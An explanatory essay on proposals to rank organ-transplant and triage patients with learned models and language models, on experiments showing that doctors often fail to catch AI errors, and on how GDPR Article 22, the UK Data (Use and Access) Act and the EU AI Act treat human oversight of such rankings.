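Germany's triage law left two doctors to estimate who was likely to survive. A computer model could make the same estimate from thousands of past cases, and researchers have proposed such models for allocating kidneys, hearts and livers and for use in emergency departments. European and British lawmakers have given people rights against decisions that a computer makes alone. Both the proposals and the laws rely on a person to check the computer's output, but experiments suggest people often do this badly.

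### What changes when a rule is learned

A committee that writes a points formula chooses every weight and can explain its choices. With a learned rule, people choose the records and the target variable, and a program finds the weights that best fit those records. The records show what hospitals did, which may not be what they should have done. If surgeons have long refused a type of kidney for a poor reason, a model trained on their refusals will predict that those kidneys are hard to place.

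The choice of target variable, which caused problems in the British liver score, also matters for these models. *Artificial Intelligence in Liver Transplantation*, a review, finds that most studies of donor matching predict survival after a transplant, while fewer estimate urgency or the benefit of a transplant over staying on the waiting list. Even a very accurate model of survival after surgery would tend to favour patients who are well enough to wait.

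A machine-learning model can also use one fact as a stand-in for another. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) note that the British liver score already includes hepatitis C. The infection can return and damage a new liver, but it is also more common among people who inject drugs. The score may therefore be marking patients down partly for expected drug use. The researchers asked 172 British adults which predictions should count when livers are allocated. More than three-quarters accepted predictions of whether a patient would take their medication or drink less. Only 21 per cent accepted predictions of a patient's contribution to society, which the Seattle committee had tried to judge. A model designed to use whatever predicts survival will not separate acceptable predictions from unacceptable ones unless its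 developers build in that distinction.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can rank patients without any allocation formula. The priorities behind their rankings come from general training on text and human feedback, and nobody at a transplant agency has chosen or approved those priorities.

### Whether a learned model ranks patients now

Statisticians estimated the weights in the British liver score and in MELD from patient records, so in that sense learned models have ranked patients for years. But these are regressions whose formulas fit on a few pages. No transplant service has announced that it ranks patients with a language model, a neural network or any other model too complicated to write out.

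Even modest refinements to allocation models are rarely adopted. *The way forward*, a chapter on allocation policy, lists 13 proposed alternatives to the original MELD and says that the United States adopted only two for liver allocation. According to *XGBoost Outperforms Traditional Transplant Regulatory Models Based on Regression*, American regulators also rely mostly on regression models to judge transplant programmes.

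Machine learning has also been used elsewhere in organ allocation. MIT researchers used it to help design the American lung score, according to Healthcare IT News' *MIT AI algorithms aim to revolutionize organ transplant system*, but the finished score is a fixed formula. *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* reports that transplant services are starting to use machine-learning tools to support decisions, and discusses models that predict whether a hospital will accept a kidney. Such a model could influence who gets an organ even though it doesn't rank patients.

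### A model for leaving the waiting list

Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased American donors in 2023 went unused. Organ procurement organisations (OPOs) have argued that they skip patients on the list to keep kidneys from going unused, but each OPO judged for itself when to do so. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a model to make that judgement consistently. The model determines whether a kidney should leave the normal sequence, but not who gets it.

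The researchers used match runs from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, leaving out donors whose organs had gone out of sequence. They trained models to predict whether a patient would accept the kidney within the first 100 offers, then tested them on 21,574 other kidneys, of which 65.5 per cent had found a taker that early. A kidney leaves the sequence if its predicted chance is below a threshold:

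*threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + β)*

Here *β* is the penalty for skipping patients when a kidney would have been accepted anyway. The penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence is fixed at 1. The researchers set *β* at 0.5, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. A kidney with a 60 per cent chance of early acceptance would therefore leave the sequence, even though the normal process would probably have placed it. With *β* at 2, the threshold would be one-third and the same kidney would stay. *β* cannot be estimated from data, because it is a judgement about how much unfairness to waiting patients is worth accepting to save a kidney.

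The Arbitrator component combines two models whose rules people can read: a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a larger model. Each gives a 99 per cent confidence interval for the kidney's chance of early acceptance and recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If one model recommends an action and the other abstains, the recommendation stands. If both abstain or they disagree, the Arbitrator defers the case to a person.

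| Outcome | Share of test kidneys | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both models recommend the same action | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the decision tree recommends one | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the rule set recommends one | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 70.4% |

The Arbitrator thus settles 93.5 per cent of cases. No person took part in the study. A more complex model stood in for the human reviewer, and the last figure in the table is that model's accuracy. It did worse on the kidneys for which only one simple model had made a recommendation than on the deferred ones. The Arbitrator therefore decided some of the hardest cases, with results not much better than chance, and deferred easier ones.

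The possible benefit is large, since the Arbitrator marked 1,920 of 2,738 unused kidneys of reasonable quality for faster placement. Patients might not have received these kidneys, because the study did not test whether offering a kidney out of sequence keeps it from going unused. The published error rates also imply that the Arbitrator would have taken about 37 per cent of all the test kidneys out of sequence, including some 2,400 that patients had accepted within 100 offers. Even in 2024, OPOs skipped patients for a much smaller share of kidneys, although the two shares are not strictly comparable because the test set includes unused kidneys. Patients near the top of the list, who could be skipped, would still have reason to ask who chose *β*.

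Pollack and colleagues also had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the Arbitrator's 113 rules with 20 medical and policy documents. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which doctors have often refused although recent studies suggest that selected ones last about as well as others. The finding is plausible, but the researchers had told the agent to prioritize this kind of rule, and the agent had picked the literature itself. The more useful idea is to review rules rather than individual kidneys, because a panel of doctors could examine all 113 rules before anyone used them but could not examine 21,574 kidneys one by one while they deteriorated.

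### A simulator for hearts

In *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025) ranked patients, but only in a simulation. The current American rule sorts adults who need a heart into six levels of urgency and considers blood group, distance and waiting time. The proposed rule offers each heart to the patient who is predicted to gain the most years of life from it. It is similar to the British liver score, but without that score's five-year cap.

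The team trained its models on American records going back to 1987 and simulated the first three months of 2019. The new rule gained between 41 and 58 per cent more years of life than the current one, depending on the month. In March, it gained 1,644 years, compared with 1,039 under the current rule.

These gains are probably too high. The simulator measured success with the same survival predictions that the new rule used to choose patients, so when a prediction was too optimistic, the rule favoured that patient and the simulator counted the overestimated years as a gain. The predictions of survival after a transplant were also weak. Given two recipients, the model correctly identified which heart would last longer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the new rule's choices differed from the historical ones, the records no longer showed what would have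 happened to a patient, so the simulator assumed that the patient's condition stayed the same. In partial defence of the current rule, it aims more at preventing deaths on the waiting list than at adding years of life.

In another simulation, requiring hospitals to accept every heart increased the years of life gained by roughly 23 per cent. The researchers suggest that pressure from regulators may explain some refusals, but a surgeon may also refuse a heart because of something that isn't in the records, and the simulator has no way to count such a refusal as correct. Without the right to refuse, a doctor who knows the patient could not stop a bad match.

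### How hospitals would respond

A simulator also assumes that hospitals will keep treating patients as they did under the old rule, but a new rule may change how they treat them. The 2018 heart rule gave high priority to patients with a balloon pump, a device that doctors place in the main artery to help a failing heart. The share of transplant patients who had been on one rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent, according to Anagnostides and colleagues' 2026 position paper on incentives. The pump can cause bleeding and cut off blood to other organs, so some patients may have taken on a medical risk to gain a better place on the list.

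A learned rule would still tempt doctors to choose treatments that raise their patients' rank. Suppose a model trained on old records ranks patients with balloon pumps highly because such patients died soon without a transplant. Doctors then fit pumps to healthier patients, and a pump is no longer a good sign of danger. Retraining the model on the new records would lower the value of a pump, but doctors could move on to another treatment that raises a patient's rank. In the German liver scandal, auditors could look for dialysis that had never happened, but here the patient really has the pump, so an auditor has to decide whether the patient needed it.

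The position paper recommends relying more on facts that doctors cannot easily change, auditing a random sample of cases, and penalizing the unjustified use of devices. It also presents the opposing view that doctors who use a device to raise a patient's rank may be correcting a rule that has missed how ill the patient is. Unjustified use and such corrections can both occur in the same hospital. For patients whose illness the rule has missed, an exception with written reasons would be better than an unnecessary pump if the review board answered quickly.

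Hospitals can also influence which patients appear in the data. About 20 per cent of American heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals removed more than a third of these patients because they judged them too sick for a transplant, and recorded the reason for nearly a third as "other". Removing a dying patient can improve a hospital's published results. A model trained on these records could also underestimate how dangerous waiting is, because some patients died after removal and their deaths were not counted.

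### Asking a language model who gets the kidney

Language models have done poorly even at simple parts of the task. Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, gave three models real American records and asked whether particular patients could use particular kidneys. The test required only a compatible blood group and a similar height and weight, which a few lines of ordinary code could check perfectly. When given these criteria, the models answered correctly 80 to 88 per cent of the time.

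The models then chose one of 15 medically suitable patients for each of 20 kidneys, over repeated trials. When the researchers left blood group, height and weight out of the records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices of white patients fell from 121 to 49 out of 300, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's rose from 81 to 142. The samples were small.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human volunteers on pairs of invented patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. About 17 per cent of the volunteers' answers went against the majority, while for the models the figure ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent. In a further test, two models always preferred the younger patient and two others always preferred the lighter drinker, regardless of other differences, whereas people weighed these facts against each other. The models rarely chose to flip a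 coin when given the option.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the best model predicted 77 per cent of people's choices, up from 58 per cent, which was about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. A transplant agency that wanted to imitate public opinion could therefore use a decision tree, which it could print in full, instead of one of these models.

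In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) reported an apparently opposite but compatible finding about coin tosses. They described two patients who needed the same kidney and were identical except that one had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. About 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the usual answer across 19 versions of 12 models was to choose at random. The models rated the patient who had damaged their health about as responsible for their behaviour as people did, but answered that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis. Without that criterion, nothing distinguished the two patients, whereas patients in the earlier study usually differed in some other way.

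Many transplant doctors would agree with the models' choices here, and Germany's highest criminal court struck down a rule that excluded recent drinkers. But a hospital that used such a model would adopt a disputed moral position that no committee had debated. That position might also vary with the model, since one of the 12, Llama 4 Scout, almost always chose the patient without the bad habit.

A model's answer can also depend on whether the software keeps the earlier conversation in memory, a design choice that a programmer would probably not think of as medical policy. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide priority between two patients, then asked again after adding a sentence about something like income, sex or military service. They ran one version in which the model could see its earlier answer and one in which it could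 not. The effect of the added sentence differed significantly between the versions in 16 of 32 comparisons.

The same concerns apply to triage in emergency departments. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage by language models, cites a study of nine models and 1.7 million answers that found social and demographic biases in all the leading systems. It also cites evidence that removing a patient's sex or race from the notes is not enough to prevent bias, because other details can trigger it. The allocation tests used older models than the best available in December 2026. Newer models may answer differently, so a hospital would need to repeat its checks with every update.

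### Whether doctors catch the errors

Speakers at a transplant conference in Toronto repeatedly stressed that clinicians must oversee AI (Bhat, 2026, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*). Experiments on diagnosis give some idea of what that oversight would achieve.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, while those who got sound advice scored 85 per cent. The doctors could ignore the chatbot and consult other sources, and their training had covered its weaknesses.

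Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent. Explanations of the AI's advice may not help much either. In a study of 457 American hospital clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), a deliberately biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. When clinicians also saw pictures of what had influenced the model, the loss was 9 points, which was not a significant improvement.

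Doctors also reject or overlook good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. So a person who can overrule a model may make its good answers worse as well as let its bad ones through, and telling that person to be more sceptical could reduce the second problem but aggravate the first.

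Long use of AI may also weaken the overseer's own skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28 per cent before its introduction to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

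None of these experiments involved ranking patients for an organ, which is probably harder to supervise. A diagnosis eventually proves right or wrong, but if a model ranks the wrong patient first, the transplant may still succeed and the surgeon will see no sign of the error.

### Green's objection and its critics

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that the assurance of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and shifts blame from the people who chose it to the worker who failed to correct it.

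Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. The rewriting of the American kidney rule came fairly close to this process, but it took ten years.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it, treat the patient with dignity or slow the process down. They want lawmakers to specify which role the person should fill, since someone suited to one may be useless in another. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who would remove the human altogether, but it does not resolve Green's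 main worry, because a kind and articulate doctor could make an unfair ranking easier to accept.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that to be effective, an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. A transplant surgeon usually has the self-control and the right intentions. The surgeon also has the facts to judge whether an organ suits the named patient and can refuse it, but has neither the facts nor the power to oversee the order in which patients are ranked.

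Green's argument is therefore stronger against describing the surgeon as the overseer of the ranking than against the surgeon's actual job of catching a damaged organ or a patient's new infection. A health service needs both that check and a separate group that examines the ranking across many patients, as the OPTN's lung committee did when it found the blood group O error.

### The right to a human decision

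Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The right covers decisions made by old formulas as well as by AI. Explicit consent, a contract or a national law with suitable safeguards can justify an exception. If the decision uses health data, it also needs either explicit consent or a basis in law for reasons of substantial public interest.

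In a German match run, a surgeon sees only the offer for the patient ranked first. The decision about that patient is clearly not automated, because the surgeon examines the offer and may refuse it. But software ranks another patient second, agency staff follow that order, and no doctor compares the two patients.

Whether Article 22 protects the second patient depends on what counts as the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. An organ agency that follows a match run relies on it at least as heavily. The agency could argue that the only decision is to transplant the organ into the first patient, and that the second has lost only a chance. That argument is hard to accept when the second patient is about to die, but no court appears to have settled the question for organs.

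Even if the second patient is right, the ranking would probably be upheld, because German law requires allocation by set criteria and a fair distribution of organs is a strong public interest. The dispute would then be about the safeguards, such as whether the patient can have a person review the ranking. The organ would already have been transplanted into someone else by the time of any review, so this safeguard would mainly help with the next offer.

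Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate personal characteristics such as health. The Act loosened the restrictions for most decisions but kept them strict for those that use health data. People subject to a significant automated decision must be told about it and be able to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

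The liver score is clearly profiling. A surgeon who studies an offer for 45 minutes and may refuse it is meaningfully involved in the decision about the patient named in the offer. For a patient further down the ranking, NHSBT could argue that the people who designed the score were involved, but the Act's test is involvement in taking the decision, and the designers did their work years earlier. NHSBT's own description of its software gives evidence both for and against human involvement, because it says clinicians make the final decision but also offers patients human intervention over their rank, which is one of the safeguards for automated decisions.

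### The EU AI Act and the match run

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the design of systems as well as individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

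These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, no hospital in the EU has to meet Article 14 for a triage system in December 2026.

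A learned model that ranked patients for ventilators in a pandemic would very probably fall under the triage category. A SOFA table would not, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A match run is harder to classify. Allocating a kidney to someone who has waited five years on dialysis is not emergency triage in any ordinary sense, although ranking patients with sudden liver failure might be. Another high-risk category covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to assess who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. This could include an organ agency's software, but its lawyers might argue that everyone on the waiting list is already eligible and the software only ranks them. The software might also count as a medical device, in which case the later date would apply.

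It is also unclear whether a fitted regression such as MELD is AI under the Act, since the computer only calculates a fixed formula. If regulators treat such formulas as ordinary software, Article 14 will not apply to today's liver rankings, but it could apply to a learned model that replaced the formulas.

If the Act's human oversight requirement does apply, an agency that names the surgeon as the overseer would probably fail it, because the surgeon can disregard the offer for the patient in first place but cannot reverse the order or give the organ to someone lower down. The agency's own duty staff are the more natural choice, since they can see the whole list and halt an offer. They would need authority to question a rank, and grounds for doing so beyond the figures the computer has already used. The Act does not specify how often they must catch mistakes for their oversight to count as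 effective.
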